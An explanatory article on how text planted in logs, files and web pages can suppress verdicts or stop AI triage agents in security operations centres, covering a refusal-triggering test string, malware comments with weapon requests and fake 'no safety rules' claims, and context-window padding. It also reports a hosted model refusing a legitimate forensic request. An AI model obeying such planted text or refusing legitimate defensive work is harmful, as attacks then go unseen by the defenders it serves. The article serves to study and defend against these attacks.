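# How injected text can blind AI agents in security operations centres

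## How security operations centres use language-model agents

A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. Web servers, laptops, mail gateways and cloud accounts send it logs, events and alerts, collectively called telemetry. A security information and event management (SIEM) system stores, searches and correlates these records. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding whether each is harmless, suspicious or an attack, and how urgent it is. In the past two years, many SOCs have handed part of this work to agents, programs in which a large language model reads the evidence, calls tools such as database searches, and writes a conclusion. An agentic SOC uses such agents to investigate alerts, reach verdicts and sometimes take action.

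Attackers write much of the text that the agents read. Anyone who sends a request to a web server chooses most of the words the server records about it, and an agent may later read those words next to its own instructions. Text planted there can stop the agent, lead it to judge malicious activity harmless or misdirect its tools, and the SOC may then miss an attack even though its SIEM holds the evidence. Whether that happens depends on where the language model sits in the pipeline and on what the surrounding code does with its output.

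### Why SOCs adopted agents

In a conventional SOC, junior "Tier 1" analysts look at every alert first and forward the relevant ones to more experienced colleagues (Oniagbi, 2024, *Evaluation of LLM Agents for the SOC Tier 1 Analyst Triage Process*). Many alerts are false positives, which wrongly indicate an incident, and many others are only informational. Analysts who see too many alerts stop reacting to them, which is known as alert fatigue. Oniagbi cites an earlier study in which 31.9% of security analysts admitted that they no longer paid attention to alerts for this reason.

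Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, commissioned a survey of 250 IT and security professionals. According to IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026), 74% of their organisations receive more than 50 alerts a day, and over a quarter receive more than 500. An investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, so 50 alerts would take about 62 hours, a full working day for eight analysts. Organisations therefore leave some alerts uninvestigated, and respondents estimated the share at 28% on average. Six in ten respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) gives higher figures, with more than 3,000 alerts a day at enterprises and nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated in many organisations. These estimates are rough, and Prophet has a commercial interest in the problem,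 but such a backlog is the usual reason organisations buy agents.

The number of SOCs that use language-model agents depends heavily on what one counts. The best independent figure comes from the SANS Institute, which sells security training. Its *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools of some kind. 36% have made them part of a defined SOC workflow, and 43% use them informally. Vendors sponsored the survey, and its question covers chat assistants as well as agents, so 36% is better read as an upper limit on established agent use than as an estimate of it.

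Estimates of how many SOCs use agents vary widely. Strike48, a security startup, polled 534 security and IT leaders in the second half of 2026, and 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. In June, the research firm Gartner estimated market penetration at 1% to 5% for stand-alone SOC agents and 20% to 50% for AI assistants inside existing security products, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026). Gartner also said that many features sold as "agents" should be classed as assistants, which may explain much of the gap.

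How much autonomy agents have matters more here than how many teams use them, because an attacker gains most where an agent's verdict takes effect without human involvement. In the Strike48 poll, 30% of teams let agents act with high or full autonomy, and 47% have humans carry out or approve every action. In a separate survey of roughly 200 SOCs, described in a vendor's article in The Hacker News (2026), the use of agents grew 118% in a year, but only about 10% of respondents said that AI had delivered excellent value.

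### One request, from the web server to the verdict

Suppose an attacker sends an online shop a request with database code where the shop expects a product number. This is an attempt at SQL injection. If the shop's software pastes the code into its database query, the database will run it, and the attacker may be able to read or change records.

The web server answers the request and writes a line to its access log: the time, the sender's network address, the URL, the status code and size of the reply, and the user agent, a header in which a browser identifies itself. A collector forwards the line, a parser splits it into named fields, and the SIEM stores them. Every few minutes a detection rule searches the new records, finds characters typical of SQL in the URL field and raises an alert.

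All of this is ordinary code. The rule is deterministic, so the same record always gives the same result. A request for leniency in the user-agent field would affect the rule no more than any other string.

SOCs differ from this point on. In July 2026 Elastic, which sells a SIEM and runs it in its own SOC, published an unusually detailed description of its pipeline, *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*. The agents it lists specialise in laptops, servers, cloud accounts and office software, but a pipeline with the same structure could also handle an alert about a web request.

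A workflow, a fixed script of steps, receives every alert. Elastic chose a script over an agent because its SOC handles tens of thousands of alerts a month, and a script is fast and uses no tokens, the units of text that language-model providers charge for. The script first tries to close the alert without a model. Detection engineers tag each rule with the checks that would expose a false positive, and for alerts from cloud and sign-in services the script runs up to 16 queries to find out whether the source address belongs to the company. One query looks for a low-risk sign-in from the same address within the past 24 hours. A single match closes the alert. The attacker in the example uses a rented server with no connection to the company, so the queries find nothing and the alert goes to the next step.

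Next the script gathers context from more than 20 data sources: who owns the machine or account, what the same address did elsewhere, which other alerts have involved the same user or address in the last 72 hours, and how analysts closed similar cases. It puts the results into a note. This step also uses ordinary code, but the text it copies into the note may come from anywhere.

The Initial Triage agent is the first step to use a language model. It receives the note and a selection of the alert's fields, can look up more if it needs to, and compares the activity with the company's published research on attackers. For the web request, the agent should check whether the shop returned a normal page or a database error, and whether the same address tried other pages. Its answer must begin with a line in a fixed format that gives a verdict (true positive or false positive), an assessment (malicious,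 suspicious, unknown or benign) and a confidence (high or low). Code then checks this line. If the verdict is false positive and the confidence is high, the code attaches a note to the alert and closes it, usually within a minute of the alert and without an analyst.

Any other verdict opens a case, a shared file for the investigation. Depending on the type of alert, the script then calls specialised agents, such as one for macOS laptops or one for Amazon's cloud logs. Elastic tells these agents to record what happened and forbids them to judge it. They add their findings to the case as comments. A Final Review agent, which can read the case and the research library but cannot search the logs, writes the last verdict and a report. Code again closes the case if the verdict is a high-confidence false positive. If it is a high-confidence true positive, the workflow can raise the severity and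 message the analysts on duty.

Language models therefore write the findings and verdicts, while code determines what happens after each verdict. At two points, a few words from a model are enough to remove an alert from human view. Security teams can still discover attacks in other ways, but alerts are the more commonly reported triggers for a response. In Crowley's survey, 86% of respondents named endpoint alerts as a trigger and 78% named automated SIEM alerts, compared with 63% who named evidence from analysts who look for threats unprompted.

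Elastic claims that its own pipeline cuts triage from 30 minutes to under three, but the same article gives "15 minutes or more" as the manual time for an alert that the first agent closes. The article gives no error rate for the alerts that the agents close.

In August 2026 Elastic published an accuracy figure for a somewhat different arrangement of three agents, in which analysts close the cases themselves, often with one click in the chat program Slack. The agents' verdicts matched the analysts' closing reasons about 60% of the time at first, and 92% after the team supplied more context, including the outcomes of past cases. The improvement is probably real, since analysts who had ignored the summaries began to use them. But analysts see the agent's verdict before choosing a reason, and one of the buttons closes the case as "AI Correct", so some of the agreement may be deference. An overall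 match rate is also a poor measure of missed attacks. The article gives the hypothetical example of a detection rule that fired 50 times with 48 false positives. An agent that answered "false positive" every time would score 96% on that rule but miss the two alerts that were not false positives.

### Which fields an outsider can write

An attacker-controlled field is a log field whose content an outsider chooses. In the example, the attacker wrote the URL and the user agent, while the web server supplied the time and the status code. The attacker can choose among several network addresses, but an address is too short to hold a sentence. Other kinds of telemetry also contain attacker-controlled fields.

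| Field | How an outsider's words get into it | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| User agent | The client sends it with each web request and can set it to any text | Access to a public website |
| URL | The server logs the requested address, even if no such page exists | Access to a public website |
| DNS name (the name a computer looks up to find a network address) | The owner of a domain chooses the names under it, and a resolver logs each lookup | A domain, and some way to prompt the lookup |
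| Attempted username | Many login services record the name that someone typed, even when no such account exists | Access to a login page |
| Email header | The sender writes the subject line and the display name | An email address to write to |
| Command line | A sensor on the machine records each program that starts, with its arguments | The ability to run a program there, or a user who can be tricked into running it |

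An attacker can put text in the first five fields without a foothold inside the organisation, but usually needs one to write to the command line. The command line can hold more text than a DNS name, which the protocol limits to about 250 characters, and analysts rely on it heavily. Elastic recommends passing the first agent fields such as the command line, rule name, source address, user and host, and leaving out most others, chiefly to save tokens. This also keeps some outsiders' text away from the model, though the agent can still fetch the complete record when it needs more detail.

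Attacker-controlled text can also pass from one agent to another. If a specialised agent quotes a suspicious command line in its comment on the case, the Final Review agent reads the quotation, even though it cannot access the logs.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in data that a language model will later read while doing someone else's task. The attacker has no contact with the model. In the example, the attacker would write an instruction into the user-agent header, and the SOC's own pipeline would pass it to the model.

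An injected instruction can work because a language model takes a single sequence of tokens as its input. The SOC's instructions, the fields of the alert, the context note and any search results all go into that sequence, and the model computes each next token from all of it. Markers show which parts come from the operator and which from a tool, and developers train their models to give the operator's words priority. However, that priority is a learned tendency, and a well-placed sentence in the evidence can sometimes overcome it. The SOC cannot stop the evidence from influencing the model, because the verdict should depend on it. The agent therefore has to treat a log entry as a record of what someone sent, and never as a request to the agent.

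SQL injection also happens because a program mixes its own command with untrusted text. Programmers can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as code. The language models in general use have no equivalent safeguard.

Elastic lists prompt injection among its reasons for preferring a query to a model call wherever a query is enough. It is less careful in its August article, where it writes that giving one of its agents, the Pattern Finder, no tools "ensures that the behavior cannot be overridden by injected content". Without tools, the agent cannot run a harmful search. But it still reads the current event and the comments on past cases, and injected text in either could distort the analysis it writes, which the investigating agent then reads.

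### Refusals, and failing open or closed

A model may also return no verdict because the content appears forbidden. This refusal can come from the model itself, which declines in words, or from a safety classifier, a separate program that screens the input or output and can cut the response off. Triage agents are unusually exposed to refusals because they routinely handle attack code and phishing messages.

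When a check does not complete, the code around it fails open if it lets the item pass as harmless, and fails closed if it holds the item for review. Elastic's published workflow logic closes an alert only on an explicit high-confidence false positive and opens a case for everything else, so it should fail closed if the model returns a refusal instead of the first verdict. A workflow that closed every alert unless the model reported an attack would fail open. The two designs can produce much the same results for months, as long as the model keeps returning well-formed verdicts, so a SOC may not know which one it has until a response goes missing. The drawback of failing closed is that each held alert takes up analyst time that the agents were meant to save.

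## What it means for a monitoring pipeline to go blind

A monitoring pipeline is blind to an attack when it has recorded evidence of the attack but no verdict or action reflects that evidence. Suppose the SQL injection against the online shop worked. The SIEM holds the request and the size of the shop's reply, which was far larger than a normal product page. If the triage agent closes the alert as a high-confidence false positive, the SOC is blind to the attack. If the agent instead answers "unknown" and the workflow opens a case, the SOC is not blind, because an analyst has a reason to look at the attack even though nobody has recognised it yet.

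A pipeline is blind to particular attacks, so a SOC can miss a malicious web request while still catching a phishing email. The definition also leaves the cause open, because language models misjudge some alerts without an attacker's help. When an analyst finds an instruction in a field of a wrongly closed alert, that instruction may not have caused the closure. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of language-model triage, separated the two causes by running each case with and without planted text, from the same random seed. Verdicts flipped at a background rate of about 10%, so a single wrong closure is weak evidence that injected text caused it.

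### Seymour's four effects

John Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster shown at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026, names four effects that injected text can have on an agentic SOC: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and attacker-directed tool calls. These effects occur at different stages of the pipeline.

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) divides an intrusion detection system into event generators, analysis engines, storage and countermeasures. In an agentic SOC, sensors and collectors generate the events, the SIEM stores them, rules and agents analyse them, and response tools act as countermeasures. Injected text normally leaves the sensors and the SIEM working and interferes with analysis or countermeasures.

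When a detection is suppressed, the analysis fails at the verdict. The detection rule usually fires and the alert reaches the agent, but the agent then calls the activity harmless or leaves it out of a summary, so "verdict suppression" is a more exact name. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON poster, Sophena Wilson of Microsoft warns that the agent's reasoning stays coherent when this happens, so the failure "reads exactly like good work". Wilson recommends that SOCs instrument silent closures before worrying about noisy escalations.

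Denial of analysis stops the agent before it reaches a verdict. This blinds the SOC if the surrounding code fails open. If the code fails closed, the attack only takes up some of an analyst's time, though an attacker who can easily repeat it could still send the SOC one unfinished case after another.

Decoy investigations disrupt the choice of what to investigate by sending the agent, or an analyst who trusts its report, after an incident that never happened. A decoy blinds the SOC only if the real attack goes unexamined in the meantime. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham expected intruders to try something similar by feeding a detection system false information to distract the security staff or frame someone else.

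Attacker-directed tool calls misuse either the response stage or the searches an agent runs during an investigation. Many of these calls would not blind anyone; if an agent disconnects a healthy server, it causes damage, but people notice. A call blinds the pipeline when it removes something from view, for instance by closing a case or adding an exception to a detection rule. Attacker-directed responses also have a precedent in Ptacek and Newsham's observation that forged attacks could make a detection system block legitimate traffic.

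### Older ways of defeating monitoring

Attackers could evade detection long before SOCs used language models. The older methods differ from injected text in what the attacker needs beforehand and what an investigator can recover afterwards.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What a later investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off, deleting or altering cloud logs | Permission to change logging settings or stored files | A gap or altered files, often the command responsible, and whatever the provider keeps out of customers' reach |
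| Flooding analysts with alerts | A way to trigger many detection rules | The real alert, among a great many others |
| Forging log lines | A program that logs outside input without neutralising special characters | False entries beside true ones, and perhaps a conflicting record elsewhere |
| Evading a network sensor | Control over individual packets, and a target that handles them differently from the sensor | A misleading sensor record, and perhaps traces on the target |
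| Log4Shell | A server that logs the attacker's text with a vulnerable version of the Log4j library | The logged text and the server's outgoing connection, unless the attacker erased them |
| Injecting text for an agent | A field that reaches the agent, and a model that the text can sway | The original event, the injected text, and a wrong or missing verdict |

An intruder who destroys evidence or prevents its collection leaves the SOC with nothing to overlook, so the SOC is not blind in the sense used here. *Blinding the Watchmen* (Festinger, 2026) describes five ways to do this in Amazon's and Google's clouds: stopping the logging, deleting the storage, deleting the component that routes logs to it, making the service encrypt the logs with a key that the intruder then withdraws, and editing the stored files. All five require permissions inside the victim's account, although in Amazon's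 cloud a single permission is enough to stop a log.

These techniques are well established. According to tl;dr sec's *Perplexity's Bumblebee, Evading Cloud Logging, AI Vuln Hunting Spec*, Daniel Grzelak showed in 2016 how a small program could delete each Amazon log file as soon as the service wrote it, before a SIEM could collect it. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, records that the hacking group APT29 disabled auditing on selected Microsoft 365 accounts before stealing their email.

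Some evidence usually survives. Amazon keeps a 90-day history of management events, such as changes to settings, which customers cannot delete, and Google keeps its essential administrative logs in a similar store. Festinger notes that Amazon's history leaves out data and network events, so it may show that someone stopped the logs but not which files they then read. Amazon can also check cryptographically whether anyone has changed a stored log file. This check is on by default for logs set up through Amazon's web console, but not for those set up by command line or program. Security products also commonly raise an alert when someone tries to stop logging.

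Flooding an alert queue uses up the analysts' attention but leaves the record intact. Ordinary business activity can produce much of the flood. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related SOC alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. An attack buried in such a queue can go unanswered even though the SIEM holds all the evidence, which is blindness by the definition above. Flooding a sensor can instead keep the evidence from reaching storage, because overloaded sensors drop packets or run out of disk space, as Ptacek and Newsham describe. Both kinds of flooding require a noticeable volume of data, while injected text may need only one line.

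Log forging is easy to confuse with prompt injection because both begin with an outsider's text in a log. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in its catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a web application that expects a number and logs any input it cannot interpret. A visitor submits a word followed by an encoded line break and a sentence in the log's format, which adds a second entry recording a logout that never happened. Attackers can use such entries to cover their tracks or implicate somebody else. They can also insert characters that corrupt the file's format so that the program that reads it can no longer use it, an older attack that resembles denial of analysis.

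A forged log entry misstates what happened, but an injected instruction can appear in an accurate log, such as when a web server records the user agent exactly as the attacker sent it. Programmers can prevent the forgery in MITRE's example by encoding line breaks before they write the entry, but a model could still read the encoded text and follow it. An attacker might also forge an entry that contains no instruction, for the agent to treat as evidence.

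Sensor evasion depends on a network sensor and the receiving computer interpreting the same traffic differently. The sensor copies packets as they pass and has to predict what the receiving computer will do with them. In what Ptacek and Newsham call an insertion attack, the sensor accepts a packet that the target never processes. For example, the attacker might set a packet's hop limit so low that it reaches the sensor but expires before reaching the target. The extra characters in that packet break up the string the sensor is searching for, while the target receives the attack intact. In an evasion attack, the sensor discards a packet that the target accepts. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and all four were vulnerable to both attacks.

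Injected text exploits a comparable mismatch, since a SIEM stores an instruction as a string of characters but a model may act on it. The sensors of 1998 reconstructed the traffic wrongly, whereas an AI agent can misjudge an attack that the SIEM has recorded correctly.

The closest precedent is Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in Log4j, a logging library used in a great many Java programs. Log4j interpreted certain expressions in the text it logged, so an outsider could put one in a web request and make a vulnerable server fetch code from an address in the expression and run it. As with prompt injection, the attacker needed no account, and the defender's own logging delivered the text. Log4Shell's effects were more severe and more predictable. It gave the attacker control of the server, including the ability to delete logs, whereas injected text affects an agent's conclusions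 or tool calls and works only some of the time. A software update removed the Log4Shell flaw, but no update to the language models now in general use reliably removes their susceptibility to injected text.

Injecting text requires much less access than deleting logs, and it leaves much more evidence behind. But that evidence helps only if somebody goes back to it, and a closed alert gives nobody a reason to. An investigator who does find the original event may still be unable to explain the agent's verdict unless the SOC also kept what the agent read and wrote.

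### Cases at the edge of the definition

A monitoring pipeline is blind to an alert that the SIEM stores but nobody reads, even when no agent or injected text is involved. The backlogs in Prophet Security's survey suggest that this is common. An agent that attackers sometimes fool could therefore still make a SOC less blind, if it examines alerts that analysts would never have reached. Whether the SOC ends up less blind depends on which alerts attackers can make the agent dismiss, and a high number of alerts processed doesn't show that.

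A summary can be true in every sentence and still omit the one hostile event. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes how SOC tools condense thousands of events into short narratives. Such narratives must leave out nearly everything. The SOC is blind to an omitted event if the analyst reads only the summary and no separate alert about the event reaches anyone. Attackers have an interest in causing the omission. A presentation at the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference included an example of text written to make an AI summary omit obvious signs of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords.

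Checking each event in a summary against the log will not reveal hostile events that the summary omits. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, no answer cited an event that was absent from the evidence. When the alerts concerned real attacks, 56% of the events cited by one model belonged to the attack, as did 68% of those cited by the other. These results are useful measures of accuracy, but they don't show what share of the attack's events the models left out. To measure omissions, a tester has to start from a list of hostile events and look for each one in the summary.

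A model call that fails and is retried for hours is harder to classify, because a verdict may still come. The definition therefore needs a deadline, and the sensible one is the point after which a response could no longer limit the harm. That point may come within minutes if the attacker is encrypting files, or after weeks if he is quietly reading email. Until then, the verdict is only late. In July 2026, when Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its main cloud model refused the forensic request, and switching to another model delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. Hugging Face was not blind to the attack at that stage, because its staff knew of the breach and were looking for another way to analyse it.

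A call that appears to succeed can do more harm than one that visibly fails. *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* describes an outage in Vobbili's own SOC pipeline that involved no attacker. The computer running the main model failed, and the software switched to a backup as planned. The backup answered every request, but its verdicts were empty, and the next piece of code treated an empty verdict as nothing to report. For most of an hour the system posted no verdicts, while every dashboard showed it as healthy. Vobbili learned of the problem when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day. If an attack had been recorded in that hour, the pipeline would have met the definition of blindness, at least until someone reviewed the alerts, which nothing in the pipeline marked as unfinished.

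The last case falls outside the definition. If an agent drops "noisy" events before storage to save money, and one of them was part of an attack, the SIEM has no record of that event. The loss resembles log deletion rather than a wrong verdict on a stored record. Systems commonly discard events before storage. Festinger explains that Google Cloud's log router exports only the entries that match a filter. An attacker who knows such a filter may be able to avoid matching it, but the filter doesn't follow instructions in the text it examines.

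If a model were in the same position, text inside an event could cause it to discard that event. The attacker would then have erased evidence without any permission in the victim's account, because the agent already holds the permission. If an agent instead wrote the filter for ordinary code to apply, one successful injection could produce a rule that keeps discarding later events, even those with no injected text. Copies of the discarded events might survive on the machine that produced them or in the provider's own history, but a search of the SIEM would not find them.

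## Text that stops the model before it reaches a verdict

In denial of analysis, an attacker only has to keep the agent from finishing, not convince it of anything. People have tried this with a test string that Anthropic published for developers, with requests for help on forbidden subjects, and with padding that exceeds the model's input limit. Hosted models have also refused to analyse real attacks that contained no text aimed at them, because the evidence itself looked dangerous.

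### Anthropic's test string

Starting with the Claude 4 generation, a safety classifier can cut off an Anthropic model's response partway through. The program that called the model then receives "refusal" as the stop reason, a short code for why the text ended. In September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the stop reason came without a message. The program might have received half a sentence, or nothing, and had to supply its own message to the user.

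The security researcher Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that triggered a refusal on demand so that developers could test how their programs handled one. A program has to cope with partial text, a missing explanation and a conversation that it must clean up before going on. Without the string, developers would have had to write a prompt that really broke Anthropic's policies and hope that the classifier caught it every time.

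Frichette also describes Claude stopping as soon as it read a file containing the string, and lists logs and other tool output among the places where an attacker could leave it. In the online shop example, the attacker could have sent the string as the user agent of the malicious request. If the workflow passed that field to the agent, the response would have ended before the agent gave a verdict.

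This worked only if the SOC used Claude, since the string had no special effect on other companies' models. The string also seems to have worked less reliably on web pages than in direct input. Aphyr, a blogger who added it to every page of a personal site to keep Claude away, found that Claude ignored it in ordinary paragraphs and stopped only when it was inside an HTML `<code>` tag. Aphyr tested this in Anthropic's chat product, which may process a page before the model sees it, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude would handle a log field that a SOC pastes straight into a prompt.

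A single log line containing the string could block all the remaining steps of an agent's investigation. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so to continue a conversation, a program must resend the entire history each time, including everything the tools have returned. If the string stayed in that history, every later call contained it and ended in the same way. Anthropic warned developers that refusals of any kind would continue unless they removed or changed the refused turn.

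Starting a fresh conversation for each alert would not have fully protected a SOC either. Some workflows, like Elastic's, look up recent alerts from the same address and add what they find to the next case. If such a workflow also copied the user agents, the string would have reappeared with each new alert from that address, even when the new request didn't contain it.

The string no longer works. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. A mid-May copy of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* no longer mentions a test string, and the current version of *Handle streaming refusals* doesn't mention one either. But refusals still occur, and a program must still reset the conversation after one, so any other text that trips a classifier can have the same lasting effect.

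### How a refusal can look like a finished job

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success. Programs usually detect failed requests by their error codes, so Anthropic warns that "monitoring built only on error rates won't surface it". In July 2025, Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* already classed stop reasons as part of successful responses, separate from errors. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the response has no content, as an example in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows.

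The same refusal can also look different depending on how a program accesses the model. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, uses another name for it.

| How the refusal arises | What the calling program receives | A check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier stops an ordinary call | Status 200, the stop reason "refusal", and empty or partial text | A count of failed requests |
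| A classifier stops one request in a batch | A "succeeded" result with the stop reason "refusal" | A count of batch items with errors |
| A classifier stops an agent that Anthropic hosts | An idle session, sometimes with the stop reason "end_turn" | A check of the stop reason alone |
| A classifier stops a call made through Inspect | The stop reason "content_filter" | A search for the stop reason "refusal" |
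| The model itself declines | An ordinary answer in words | Any check that ignores the answer's content |

Anthropic has made refusals easier to recognise. They now come with a structured note that usually gives a category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, developers using its agent toolkit once had to scan the event stream by hand to find a refusal, but can now read a single field. These changes help only if the SOC's code checks these fields.

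An early stop does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent's next steps depend on the model's output. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment in which the model reads a document and then chooses which checks to run. If the document stops the model, the model chooses no checks. Since no tool runs, none can fail, and the log may show a single successful call followed by an orderly end.

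In the shop example, an engineer reviewing the run later would find no failed search for database errors, because the agent never searched for them. Elastic's pipeline should fail closed here and open a case, while Vobbili's would have dropped the alert.

### An agent stopped by a Wikipedia talk page

In March 2026 somebody tried the string on a working agent, according to *The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post by clawtom. Clawtom claims to be an AI agent built on Claude and running on a framework called NanoClaw. The post includes no logs, so clawtom's account is the only evidence for the details.

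According to the post, a program fetched the agent's Wikipedia talk page, where other editors leave messages, on a schedule. Someone pasted the test string there with a comment announcing a test of Claude's "killswitch". From then on, the agent's session ended whenever the program fetched the page. From outside, this looked just like a timeout, a usage limit or a bug.

Finding the cause took twelve hours. The first clue was usage-policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent had done something forbidden. The people debugging it removed its Wikipedia task, but this didn't help because earlier runs had left the string in the stored history, and the agent kept reading it there. Someone named Bryan eventually changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the history.

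The attacker only needed to be able to edit a public page, which takes about as little access as sending a web request. The post doesn't describe any harm beyond the lost sessions and the wasted day, but the people involved knew that something was wrong and were looking for it. A SOC that handles thousands of alerts might not notice that the analysis of a few had ended early. Still, clawtom exaggerates in calling the failure silent, because the policy violations appeared in the logs and a team that watched for them could have found the cause sooner.

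### Requests for forbidden help

A vendor can patch a model so that a fixed string no longer stops it, but has to keep the policies that make the model refuse harmful requests. An attacker can therefore stop the model by placing a request that almost any commercial model would decline, such as one about building a weapon, next to the material it is supposed to examine.

In a script, the obvious place for the weapons request is a comment, which programmers write for human readers. The computer skips comments when it runs the script, but a scanner that sends the whole file to a language model includes them, so the model receives the request along with the malicious code. If the request triggers a classifier or the model refuses it, the response may end without a verdict on the code. Olejnik points out that the effect of sensitive words is less predictable than that of the test string, because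 it depends on the provider's policy and the surrounding text. Sensitive words can also work on more than one company's models.

The best-known case is Hades, a wave of malicious software packages in June 2026. It belongs to a family of attacks called Shai-Hulud, which has spread malware since 2025 by tampering with free code packages that programmers build into their own software. On 8 June the security company Socket detected malicious releases on the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* counts 37 release files across 19 packages, while SecurityWeek reports that StepSecurity, which also monitors packages, counted at least 29 packages. Some of the packages were genuine tools for biologists, and others had names resembling those of popular packages. The malware stole passwords, access tokens and other credentials from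 developers' machines.

The malicious JavaScript file in these packages opened with a long comment. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's analysis, which describes fake system instructions and text likely to trigger a model's policies. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* adds that the comment included a statement that the model was running without safety rules, followed by a request for help in making biological and nuclear weapons. StepSecurity also found an instruction to report the package as clean, an attempt at verdict suppression.

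These two approaches conflict, because a model that refuses to continue won't write the clean report. The author may have hoped that one or the other would work, depending on the scanner. Zscaler notes that both have the same result in a pipeline that counts a refusal as a pass.

Socket says the comment "appears designed for AI-mediated analysis", which is a reasonable reading because the comment has no effect when the program runs. Its author has not explained its purpose, and the author's identity is unclear. The group behind the earlier waves released the worm's source code on 12 May, and Zscaler is less certain who carried out the attacks after that date.

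There is very little evidence that the comment worked. One user on X asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file and received a notice that the chat had paused. Tom's Hardware calls this "by no means scientific", and a consumer chat is weak evidence about a security company's scanner, which may isolate the file from its instructions and use a model with different safeguards. The comment didn't stop Socket from finding the packages. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that Socket's researchers expected the comment to disrupt only naive systems that ask a language model first. Pattern matching, analysis of the code's structure and observation of its behaviour still worked.

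In a second case, the security company ESET found a comment of the same type in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script was written in VBScript, a Windows scripting language, and the comment asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. The code below the comment downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that downloads further malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

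ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 expected an AI system among the target's defences. The group's other habits lend this some support, because in recent attacks it also checked for programs that analysts use to take malware apart or record network traffic. But a comment is easy to add, and the group may have included it as a precaution without knowing anything about the target's tools. ESET doesn't report whether the target used an AI scanner, or whether any scanner refused the script.

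Neither ESET nor these reports on Hades give a success rate, so the size of the threat is unknown. A fair test would have to record separately how often the model failed to return a verdict and what each scanner then did with the file.

Both cases also involve files, and neither shows that forbidden text works when placed in a log field. But SOC agents do read such files. An agent may open a script after an alert about a suspicious download, and a sensor that records the contents of scripts as they run could copy the comment into the telemetry.

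### Padding that overfills the input

A model's context window limits how much text it can handle at once, including the SOC's instructions, the evidence and the model's answer. An attacker can try to fill that window with useless text. ESET mentions a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, whose principal file repeated a stock phrase of chatbot flattery tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. ESET says the attacker apparently hoped the padding would use up the context window and keep the model from reaching the script, but it doesn't name the package or report any scanner's results.

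What happens to an oversized file depends on the pipeline:

- The model's provider may reject the request with an error, which the SOC's ordinary monitoring has a good chance of catching.
- The model may begin an answer and run out of room. Anthropic marks this with a stop reason of its own, according to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, but a program has to look for it.
- The SOC's code may cut the file down to size before the call. The model then gives a verdict, perhaps a confident one, on the part of the file it received.

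Strictly, only an error or an unfinished answer is denial of analysis. A truncated file produces a wrong verdict, which is harder to notice because the check is recorded as complete.

The largest measurement comes from Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026). Cloudflare hosts small programs called Workers for its customers and uses language models to look for abuse among them. Its researchers took 100 known malicious or abusive scripts, added varying numbers of comments claiming that the code was safe, and gave the results to seven models in 18,400 calls. The effect of those claims falls under verdict suppression, but file size had an effect even in the original scripts.

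| Size of the script | Number of scripts | Share the models flagged, with no comments added |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% |

Cloudflare attributes the drop partly to dilution: a few malicious lines are hard to find among thousands of harmless ones, even when the whole script fits in the model's context window. Its own figures suggest that truncation caused much of the drop. The models' context windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB of code, so none of them could have read a script of more than 3 MB in full, and Cloudflare shortened 47 of the 100 scripts to fit. Cloudflare also compared different scripts instead of enlarging the same one step by step, so the large scripts may have been harder to judge for other reasons.

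The phrase repeated in the npm padding has 24 characters. Given these limits, about 16,000 repetitions would fill the smallest window in Cloudflare's test, and about 117,000 would fill the largest. Tens of thousands of repetitions would therefore overflow some models' windows but fit in others. These figures are approximate because windows are measured in tokens, and the number of characters in a token varies.

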